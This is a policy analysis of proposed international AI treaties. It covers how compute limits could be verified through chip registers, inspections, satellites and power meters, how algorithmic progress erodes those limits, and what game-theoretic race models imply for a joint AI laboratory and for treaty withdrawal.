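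Older chips are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Some may be in known data centres, but many could be elsewhere. If the low estimate is right and investigators trace 99.9% of the smuggled chips, a violator could still use the remaining 100 to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP within a year. Breaking a limit of 10^27 in the same time would require running four-fifths of all the smuggled chips on one job.

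MIRI's timetable for finding existing chips is ambitious. Authorities would be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because most chips are in a small number of very large sites. But the ten-day deadline for 1,000-chip clusters is hard to reconcile with the admission that nobody knows whether sites of that size are easy to find. The plan assumes that governments will have spent months searching before the treaty takes effect, and that most owners will report themselves. Scher said in his talk that people usually obey the law, which is a fair assumption about universities and start-ups but less so about a ministry with a secret project.

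### Inspectors, satellites and power lines

Governments have long inspected sensitive sites for other purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and keeps more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. No treaty yet gives foreign inspectors similar access to AI data centres. The MIRI draft would station inspectors permanently at declared sites, install tamper-proof cameras there, and allow "challenge" inspections of suspected undeclared sites.

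A serious weakness of these challenge inspections is that the draft's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want to look. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, which is plenty when searching for 80,000 chips but too few when searching for 80.

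Satellites can watch for new data centres without anyone's permission. An H100 uses roughly as much electricity as an American home, so a site with more than 10,000 of them needs a substation and large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat. Even commercial satellite images show these power lines. Inspectors would still have to visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that they are not disguised data centres. Satellites are much less useful for finding sites with 1,000 chips, and no help with sites of 100. Satellite and power evidence can therefore help governments enforce a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP with methods they already have, but it does little to help enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

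### Measuring the work inside a known site

Inspectors who know where every chip is must still find out what each one is doing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that lawfully runs chatbots could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours if it switched to training. If it diverted only one chip in a hundred, it would need 29 days. Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP with the same diversion would take 79 years. Measurements that are wrong by a few per cent would therefore be good enough to enforce the higher limit, but inspectors relying on them could easily miss a violation of the lower one.

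The most informative measurements would come from the chips themselves. Two existing security features would help. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing lets several parties run an agreed program on data they do not show each other. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore, a British chip designer, have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

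Verification would extend these features so that each chip keeps a signed record of its work. An agreed program would examine the record and report to the inspector only whether the chip had passed. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues expected that hackers could break the current versions. An owner who wanted to cheat would also have the chips in its own building, and could have a government's resources. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist such an owner would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since.

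Inspectors could also fit network taps to chips already in use. A tap would copy the data passing between chips, and a small computer that both sides had examined would check whether the traffic matched the work the owner had declared. The strongest versions, however, would need new hardware around the chip. RAND lists both the taps and the method of analysis among the unsolved engineering problems.

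A cruder check uses power meters. The owner declares its jobs, and inspectors repeat small samples of them on a trusted computer and add up the computing that all the declared jobs should have required. If the site's power use implies much more computing than that, the declaration is missing some work. Scher compares this to checking a cryptocurrency transaction, where verifying an answer takes much less work than finding it. Power meters are ordinary equipment, but inspectors cannot yet reliably convert their readings into numbers of operations or spot a declaration designed to survive sampling. The repeated samples are also hard to check against the original results, because the same model can give slightly different results when it runs twice on the same input.

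Inspectors could verify a total ban more simply than a cap, by limiting the connections between small groups of chips. The groups could still answer users' questions, which requires little communication between them, but they could not train a model together efficiently, because chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model. In Scher's example of 64-chip groups, one group on its own would need about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI study, considers these limits promising and probably feasible with existing technology, but warns that they have numerous drawbacks. Under a cap, a company training lawfully needs fast connections between thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to measure the training run instead.

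As a fallback, the MIRI draft also says that if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off and inspectors will confirm that it stays off. This makes the ban less dependent on unfinished technology, but it could shut down many chips, since inspectors would often be unsure what current chips are doing. Under a cap, switching off those chips could stop the frontier training that the agreement was meant to permit.

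### Staff, informers and spies

Every computing project needs staff, and some of them may reveal what it is doing. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and intelligence work are the only parts of RAND's system that governments could use almost immediately. Baker and colleagues count them as three layers of verification, alongside on-chip features, network taps and power sensors. Ideally, each of the six could expose a violation even if the others failed.

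Their effectiveness is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A secret site with 80,000 chips would need builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, perhaps thousands of people over several years. A site with 80 chips might need a few people with security clearances. Intelligence agencies may also be unwilling to reveal how they learned something, so a government that was not shown the evidence would have to take the accusation on trust.

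The MIRI draft would try to protect informers by voiding any confidentiality agreement that prevented a disclosure, forbidding governments to punish informers or their relatives, and having members offer asylum. It would not pay informers, partly because a government might see payment as encouraging its citizens to betray it. An official in an authoritarian state might still reasonably doubt that foreign protection would reach his family in time.

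These methods could also be abused. RAND warns that better lie-detection technology, for instance, could be misused, and recommends limiting the scope of verification so that governments cannot use it to gather power. Limiting the scope is easier with a high threshold, because few people work on such large projects. A search for groups of 17 chips would take inspectors into universities, hospitals and small companies.

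### A fixed line in a moving field

A threshold counts the operations used in training, but better algorithms can train an equally able model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need about 1.4×10^24 in six years. A violator could then train it in a year with about 110 chips, instead of the 80,000 needed today.

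The table shows both effects. The third column gives the size of the training run needed, with today's algorithms, to match the best model developers could lawfully train under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years from now | Compute needed to match today's 10^27 model | What a 10^24 limit then allows, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 9×10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
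| 6 | 1.4×10^24 | 7×10^26 |

If the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a developer could lawfully build something comparable to a GPT-4-sized model under the 10^24 limit within three years, and match a model the size of Grok 4 within six. That rate is a historical average, and progress can be much faster. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone reduced the compute required by a factor of about seven. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which also counts improvements made after training, uses a factor of ten a year. At that rate, the fall from 10^27 to 10^24 would take three years.

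Negotiators can respond by lowering the limit, and most drafts provide for this. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms or raise it if that were safe. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

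Each reduction in the limit makes it harder to verify. To hold capability steady against a threefold improvement every year, negotiators would have to lower a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in a little over four years, and shrink the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites from 16 H100s to a single chip in about two and a half. Scher and colleagues write that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

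Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND, conclude more modestly that it is probably impossible to stop people indefinitely from using a particular amount of compute or gaining a particular capability. Verifiers could instead monitor the newest and largest systems, giving governments time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. Limits on chip manufacturing, or on algorithmic experiments that need a lot of compute, could buy more time at considerable cost.

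A cap erodes differently. Inspectors can keep checking a limit of 10^27 FLOP with the same satellites and meters for years, because 10^27 operations will always need a great deal of hardware. But models trained under the limit will keep improving, and faster than under a ban on research, because the companies keep their staff and continue their experiments. After three years, a lawful run at the limit would be equivalent to a run of 2.7×10^28 FLOP today, so the cap would no longer restrain much even if inspectors confirmed that everyone was complying.

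### Scattered and shared chips

Distributed training, like algorithmic progress, makes small sites more useful. Developers can already train a model across several data centres, with some loss of efficiency, and better methods would reduce that loss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this among the main difficulties for inspectors, because a run that would be obvious at one site might look innocuous when split across ten. The problem is worse for a low limit. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a year from sites of 1,000 chips, a violator would have to link about 80 sites and keep them all hidden, whereas 10^24 FLOP would take only part of one site.

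Verification is harder when the same chips handle both training and everyday use, even at known sites. A government that controls a data centre could try to disguise training as answering users. Newer training methods make this easier, because a model that learns from the results of its own attempts spends much of its training running, as it does when it answers users. The clear difference in traffic between the two kinds of work may therefore fade, and connection limits depend on that difference. MIRI's researchers say that some of their methods are highly specific to today's language models.

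When a developer trains a finished model further, inspectors also have to know whether to add the new operations to the old ones. The MIRI draft deals with this through a separate limit on retraining older models. Forethought's treaty text has no such clause, so the treaty's members would first have to agree on what counts as one training run.

Some gains require no further training. Models can now improve their answers by using more compute on each question, a method that became prominent with OpenAI's o-series models. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that their reliance on training limits may not last. Under a treaty, inspectors could monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, but they would then need access to ordinary customers' activity. The draft avoids this on the grounds that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding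 up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement would need reassessing with each generation of models, and it is the assumption most likely to fail if negotiations take several years.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft would counter erosion by slowing the progress that causes it. It would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor and open to review, and "banned" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or industrial robots would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. Developers training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in their code would be evidence of forbidden research.

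If one accepts the need for a halt, the case for restricting algorithmic research is strong. A limit on compute alone leaves algorithms free to improve, and at the rate calculated above, they would soon undo it. Even an imperfect restriction would help. If it only slowed the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.7, developers under a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need about five and a half years, instead of less than three, to train a model equivalent to GPT-4 in scale.

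Verification would concentrate on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the researchers critical to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. American and Chinese officials would interview former researchers, monitor their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website would also track where researchers are and take the auditors from an international agency.

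Detecting forbidden research would be far harder than detecting a large data centre. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm, and from outside they look the same as people doing permitted work. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. His colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large efforts, but concede that a small group exploring a different approach to AI could escape attention. Small groups have mattered in this field. For example, eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

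The restriction is also open to abuse, because a state that may track AI researchers, read their work and punish them for publishing it could use the same powers against critics. MIRI replies that, without an agreement, superintelligence could place unprecedented power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, and it proposes safeguards such as shared control and a narrow scope. This is a serious answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade those who think it distant or impossible, because for them the draft creates a definite intrusion to prevent an unlikely event.

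The boundary between permitted and forbidden work is hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a chatbot. The draft lets the technical body interpret and change the categories, subject to a veto by the United States or China, so a university elsewhere could find its work illegal without its own government having had a say. Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI will be negligible. That seems optimistic, since the draft also restricts advances in making AI-relevant chips, and the same factories and processes make chips for phones.

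The precedents supporters can point to mostly concern knowledge that few people had. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine. A more encouraging example is from 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed among themselves to avoid certain genetic experiments until they knew more. But they were worried by their own work and expected to resume it, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger, and MIRI asks them to stop for what may be decades.

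### Which rule is easier to check

Whether governments could detect a violation at an undeclared site depends mainly on how high the limit is. Intelligence services can probably already find data centres of about 10,000 H100s, which could do about 1.3×10^26 FLOP in a year. A limit of around 10^26 FLOP is therefore roughly the lowest that governments could check by looking for large sites. It leaves some room for error, because a violator who scattered its chips would lose efficiency and need more people. At 10^25 FLOP, governments would also need a good register and cooperative staff, and at 10^24 they would depend on them almost entirely.

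At a declared site, a ban is simpler to verify than a cap set at the same level. Inspectors can restrict the connections between chips, switch off doubtful ones, and treat any large training job as a violation. Under a cap, they have to monitor lawful training runs from start to finish, protect the companies' secrets, and settle disputes about what to count. If the cap also has a test of purpose, as Forethought's does, inspectors will need reliable ways to predict what a model could be made to do, which nobody yet has. A cap on size alone would be much easier to verify, and exceeding it slightly would matter little.

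The easiest rule to verify would therefore be a ban on training above 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP outside the joint laboratory, with no exceptions. Such a ban could create either a monopoly or coexistence, depending on how far national programmes had advanced when states signed. If the largest runs have kept growing at their earlier pace, they have already passed 10^27, and Forethought's limit would be a total ban for the leading companies. The hardest of the proposed limits to verify is 10^24, the figure in both MAGIC and the MIRI draft. Its supporters accept that difficulty because they think larger models may be dangerous, and the difficulty of inspection doesn't show that they are wrong.

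A higher limit makes inspectors' work easier for a limited time. If negotiators lowered it every year to keep pace with improvements in algorithms, a limit of 10^26 would reach 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. Governments could use those years to build the registers, taps and secure chips that a lower limit needs, but they would have to start before the agreement took effect. They would also have to decide what to do if inspectors arrived after a violator had finished training a model, since what the violator could do then would depend on how quickly the others responded.

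## Whether a joint laboratory slows or speeds a race

A joint laboratory leaves fewer organisations in a race only if its members close their own frontier programmes. If those programmes stay open, the laboratory is one more competitor. Supporters of both designs still promise less racing. Since 2013 researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races. The models show which assumptions make a joint laboratory helpful or harmful, but they cannot predict how likely a disaster is, because the modellers choose the input values.

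### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely, so the losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

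A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, skill matters little, so a team can overtake a more skilled one by dropping a few precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All have chosen the same s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by about ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because a rival would otherwise have built a safe AI with probability s. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI would be ε more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

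Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, x, and for teams that know everyone's. In the table, k is en − e + 1, and Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. No safety level can exceed 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | x/k | 1 − µn/((n+1)k), or k^n/((n+1)µ^n) if µ ≥ k |
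| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), plus (µ−e)^(n+1)/(e(n+1)µ^n) if µ ≥ e |

Suppose there are two racers, say an American and a Chinese programme, with µ = 1. They could keep their programmes and found a third laboratory together, or they could merge. The formulas apply only to two or more teams, so the bottom row below comes from the model's set-up, in which a laboratory without rivals gains nothing by cutting precautions.

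| | Hostility 1, teams know nothing | Hostility 1, teams know their own or everyone's capability | Hostility 0.5, teams know nothing | Hostility 0.5, teams know their own | Hostility 0.5, teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racers | 50% | 67% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three racers | 67% | 75% | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two that merge, with no rival left | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a third team raises the risk by between 7 and 33 percentage points. If two of three teams merged, the race would move from the middle row to the top one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

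A coexisting laboratory adds a team to the race, but it could offset the added risk by making the teams less hostile to one another. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on hostility (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). Going from two teams to three therefore does not raise the risk if hostility falls by a third, and going from five to six does not raise it if hostility falls by a sixth. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects as one way to build trust, but their model does not link founding a laboratory to a fall in hostility.

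The zeros in the bottom row depend on the assumption that anyone willing to go slowly enough can achieve complete safety, which critics of MAGIC's exemption deny. The model also gives a merged team the same range of capability as any other team, although two programmes that pooled their engineers would probably be stronger than either one alone.

Adding a team can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With µ = 4 and hostility of 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. This exception probably doesn't apply well to today's race, because companies publish benchmark scores and know roughly where they stand.

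### Adding a laboratory, or sharing everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion about the number of laboratories by different reasoning. In the model, laboratories in one country each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it adds.

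| Laboratories | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under one common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

Starting from three laboratories, adding one raises the risk by 6 points, and merging two lowers it by 22. A monopoly that owned the whole prize would also choose to go slowly, because it would weigh danger against delay as the laboratories do under the common rule. The figures are scenarios. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the pull of the prize so that three racers would go that fast. The direction of the results deserves more trust than their size, but it depends on the model's assumption that merged laboratories would not use their combined chips to go faster.

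Gan's most interesting result for coexistence is that no laboratory has to close. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A joint laboratory whose members pooled all their frontier findings would come close to this.

Most coexistence proposals require much less. The joint laboratory publishes its results while companies keep theirs private, which helps every racer but leaves the prize unchanged. Gan adds that delaying publication restores part of the head start, that private research restores the reason to hurry, and that foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, can read whatever is published.

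### What a coexisting laboratory could share

Safety research is the least controversial thing to share, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to expect that sharing it would also slow a race. In its model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of their top speed. There is no risk while both firms stay within what safety knowledge covers, but once the leader goes beyond it, a disaster can strike both. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

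If the disaster rate is constant beyond the safe level, lasting restraint is impossible when that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and all-out racing by both firms is unstable when it is above (1 − g)α. Between the two values, either can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and a disaster rate of 0.3, the firms race if safety knowledge advances at half their top speed (g = 0.5). At three-quarters, they could race or hold back. At nine-tenths, at least one firm would do better to slow down. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that stays safe gives up less growth.

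In other models, racers respond to safety improvements by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, a 25% improvement in the yield of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace, but they speed up and the risk falls only to 66%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds a case in which the whole gain can vanish. Rivals who are holding back a technology because it is too dangerous may deploy it once it becomes somewhat safer.

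The disagreement arises from different assumptions about whether a safe speed exists. Fudenberg and Koh assume one does, so better safety research raises that speed. In Gan's model some danger always remains, and reducing it weakens the reason to wait. Shared safety research would probably still lower the total risk in most cases, but faster development would offset part of the improvement. The research may also come too late, because a race would itself make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

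It is harder to judge how knowing each other's progress affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to keep, since a firm that can hide a new model for long enough can build a lead before its rival reacts. The findings differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move. Today's companies release AI models every few months, so their race looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's, though a final sprint to a decisive system might look more like Armstrong's.

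Ignorance of a rival's progress can also do harm, which neither model covers well. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) describes how a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Scientists from different countries working in one building could correct some overestimates, but they would learn little about the programmes that matter, which are the ones governments keep at home. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that verification slows a race during development but makes its last stage less stable.

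Agreement about the danger may not be enough to slow a race either. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on a model in which a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally. Each racer expects the same loss from a disaster whether it goes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Under these assumptions, a joint laboratory could convince every government that the risk was high and still not slow any of them.

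Sharing the winnings reduces the motive to race more directly. In Gan's model, if three laboratories had equal odds of winning the prize whatever their speed, they would take 55 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. Gan warns that this overstates the prize's role, because the two causes of racing multiply each other. Removing the prize accounts for 91% of the improvement if it happens first, but only 39% if laboratories already have to count all the danger they create. The effect is large either way. But a coexisting laboratory that divides only its own modest revenue would hardly reduce the prize, because most of the winnings would go to the companies. To reduce it, members would have to pool what their companies earn, which is close to what Intelsat for AGI proposes for a contractor.

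A joint laboratory could also speed up the race. Kapelko models cooperation as a sudden rise in the value of both partners' projects when they pool computing, data and designs. A developer launches once its project's value reaches a threshold. Cooperation does not change that threshold, so both partners launch sooner and have less time for safety research. In his model, the chance of a safe launch after τ years of that research is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the yearly rate of learning. If λ is 0.2, five years give a 63% chance and four years 55%. Kapelko would charge partners a fee equal to the damage they add and spend it on safety research. He concedes that this fails if the research also makes AI more capable, which is a common complaint about safety research. The paper is a preprint by one author, but its basic point, that pooling resources for capability speeds up development, does not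 depend on the mathematics.

How much harm a new competitor does depends on how capable it is. A 2020 survey, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If they all counted equally in Armstrong's simplest formula, adding a 73rd would make no visible difference. When every team's capability is known, only the two most capable teams matter. The European Future AI Initiative, with its small computing budget, would therefore not affect the race at the frontier. A laboratory with the budget to reach second place could make the race worse.

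### The gap between leader and follower

In Armstrong's formula for known capabilities, s = Δ/e, the winner's safety level (s) is its lead (Δ) divided by the hostility between teams (e). A narrow lead is dangerous because the leader takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. With hostility at its maximum, halving the lead halves the winner's safety level. On this account, a joint laboratory that spread know-how from the leader to the follower would make the race more dangerous, and a coalition that pulled further ahead would make everyone safer.

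Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that closing the gap between rivals can either raise or lower the risk. In their model a state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands it better, and a disaster harms both sides. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. If they are very hostile and the follower is not far behind, the follower takes more risk because it has no other chance of winning. Catching up lets it be more careful, which lowers the shared risk.

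The results differ because the second-placed team in Armstrong's model never wins, so it never has a reason to gamble, while the follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed* may win by luck. Which model fits the United States and China depends on how hostile they are to each other and how far apart they are in the race.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the gap between Chinese and American AI models at six months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures rest mostly on released models, and companies in both countries keep stronger ones private for a time. China has far fewer chips but seems to make up for some of the shortage with good engineering and with methods that American companies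 have already shown to work.

A lead of six or seven months seems small enough that the follower would still try to catch up. If so, a policy that widened the lead slightly might make Beijing more reckless, while one that widened it a lot might make Beijing give up. The model has no scale in months, so nobody can use it to work out how large that lead would have to be.

### A coalition monopoly and China

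A coalition monopoly would end the race among its own companies, but how that changes the total risk depends on the rival left outside. Suppose four companies inside a coalition and one outside race with an average hostility of 0.5. With µ = 1 and no information, the risk is 60%. If the four merge, two teams remain, and if those two are bitter enemies, with a hostility of 1, the risk is 50%. If the average hostility had been 0.4 before the merger, the risk would already have been 50%, and the merger would not have reduced it, because merging friendly competitors leaves the most hostile relationship in place.

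The coalition's better argument is that it could build a lead and then use it to proceed more cautiously. At the past rate of growth in training compute, the larger runs that Forethought wants would add roughly nine months of progress if they were three times the usual size, and about eighteen if they were ten times. Combined with a gap of six or seven months, that would give the coalition a substantial lead.

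But the cushion comes from reaching each level of capability earlier, so the world would have less time to prepare unless the coalition stopped and waited, which it could do only while its lead lasted. As a rough guide, the risk in Gan's model is 47% if laboratories under a common rule can delay the finish by at most twelve months, compared with 75% in the race and 6% with no limit on delay. All of this assumes that China does not respond to the larger runs by spending more.

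Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the same question for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging Western projects would end the race between them and might lengthen the Western lead, but a single state-backed project could also look more threatening to China and push it to go faster. They judged the overall effect on racing unclear and leaned against centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power. They argued from plausible reactions, without a model or data, but their uncertainty seems right because the effect depends on how one government would interpret another's intentions.

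Katzke and Futerman examine that reading in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They dispute the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They see it as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. They argue that superintelligence is worth racing for only if it gives a decisive military advantage, and that in that case the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy are also greatest.

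Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a government that is more than two-thirds sure the other will hold back too. If racing alone were worth 5, a government would do better to race however confident it was. With the first set of values, a joint laboratory that included both countries could make restraint the better choice just by raising confidence from, say, 50% to 70%. A coalition that left China out and announced much larger training runs would lower China's confidence.

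The answer depends mainly on whether governments see the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do. A leader who thinks that his own scientists can control a superintelligence will value racing alone at more than 4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it isn't obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that racing would add to nuclear instability and undermine safety research. Governments that came to believe this would see less to gain from either racing or building a coalition to win.

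Forethought accepts that its project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. Even assembling the coalition could start a race. Forethought lists threats that other democracies might use to bring the United States into the project, including building an "Airbus for AGI", cutting corners to go faster, and selling model weights to China. In that case, a coexisting laboratory would be useful as a bargaining chip because of the danger it posed.

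In a footnote to the newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports becoming more hesitant about such a project. The speed-up from AI improving its own software may be fairly small, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people intend. If both are true, extra months at the frontier are less valuable, and so is a monopoly meant to provide them.

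### Evidence outside the models

Little of this has been tested, and the closest evidence comes from role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Races destabilised the games, and players often reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. The account relies on the experience of the people who ran the sessions, the rules they wrote already reflected beliefs about how AI races work, and players knew that no lives were at stake.

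*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment in which people and language models play the same game. Each round, two companies choose between a safe step, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe one, which advances them by 1.5. Each unsafe step raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. A race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Frontier language models followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason for caution about using them to stand in for governments in simulations. The game is also a poor match for the choice between a joint laboratory and a race. An unsafe step endangers only the company that takes it, whereas the case for a joint laboratory rests on the risk of a disaster that would affect everyone. The players also cannot merge.

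There is even less evidence that working together makes rivals friendlier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that collaboration can reduce hostility between AI laboratories, and supports its view that hostility is dangerous with a phrase from Armstrong's abstract. That phrase describes the 2013 model, in which hostility is dangerous because of how the modellers defined it. CERN is the usual real example of collaboration, but its member states were already allies or neutrals, and the Soviet Union had its own accelerators. The atomic talks of 1946 were between real rivals, and they did not stop either side's bomb programme.

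Organisers of simulations could test more directly whether a joint laboratory slows or speeds a race. They could let half the groups found one, require its members to close their own programmes in only some of the games, and compare how many precautions the players drop. Even well-run simulations would show only how officials and students behave in an afternoon, which is weak evidence of how a government would act if it believed its survival was at stake.

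## Withdrawal, breakout and seizure of the laboratory

A government that loses faith in a joint laboratory can leave openly, after giving the notice the treaty requires, or secretly build a system the treaty forbids. If it hosts the laboratory, it can also seize the site. The treaty's drafters can make all three harder, but a state that cannot leave lawfully has more reason to cheat.

### How treaties let states leave

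Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a party leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that nobody may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, in which case a departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 adds a narrow ground for leaving when a fundamental change of circumstances, which the parties did not foresee, radically transforms their remaining obligations. China has joined the convention, while the United States has not but accepts much of it as customary law.

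Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, writes that a departing state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. He also describes a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty. So under a monopoly design, a member could not drop the ban on national programmes and keep its seat at the laboratory unless the treaty allowed it.

Few drafters rely on these defaults, and exit clauses are widespread, as *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) observed. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why such clauses should attract members. They protect a state from being stuck in a treaty that others have abandoned, and a long notice period makes it harder for any state to leave suddenly for a quick advantage.

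Finke surveys the exit terms of several arms-control and environmental treaties. The table uses his figures except for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where he gives a notice period of six months but Article X sets three.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Grounds for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | 2 years | None needed |
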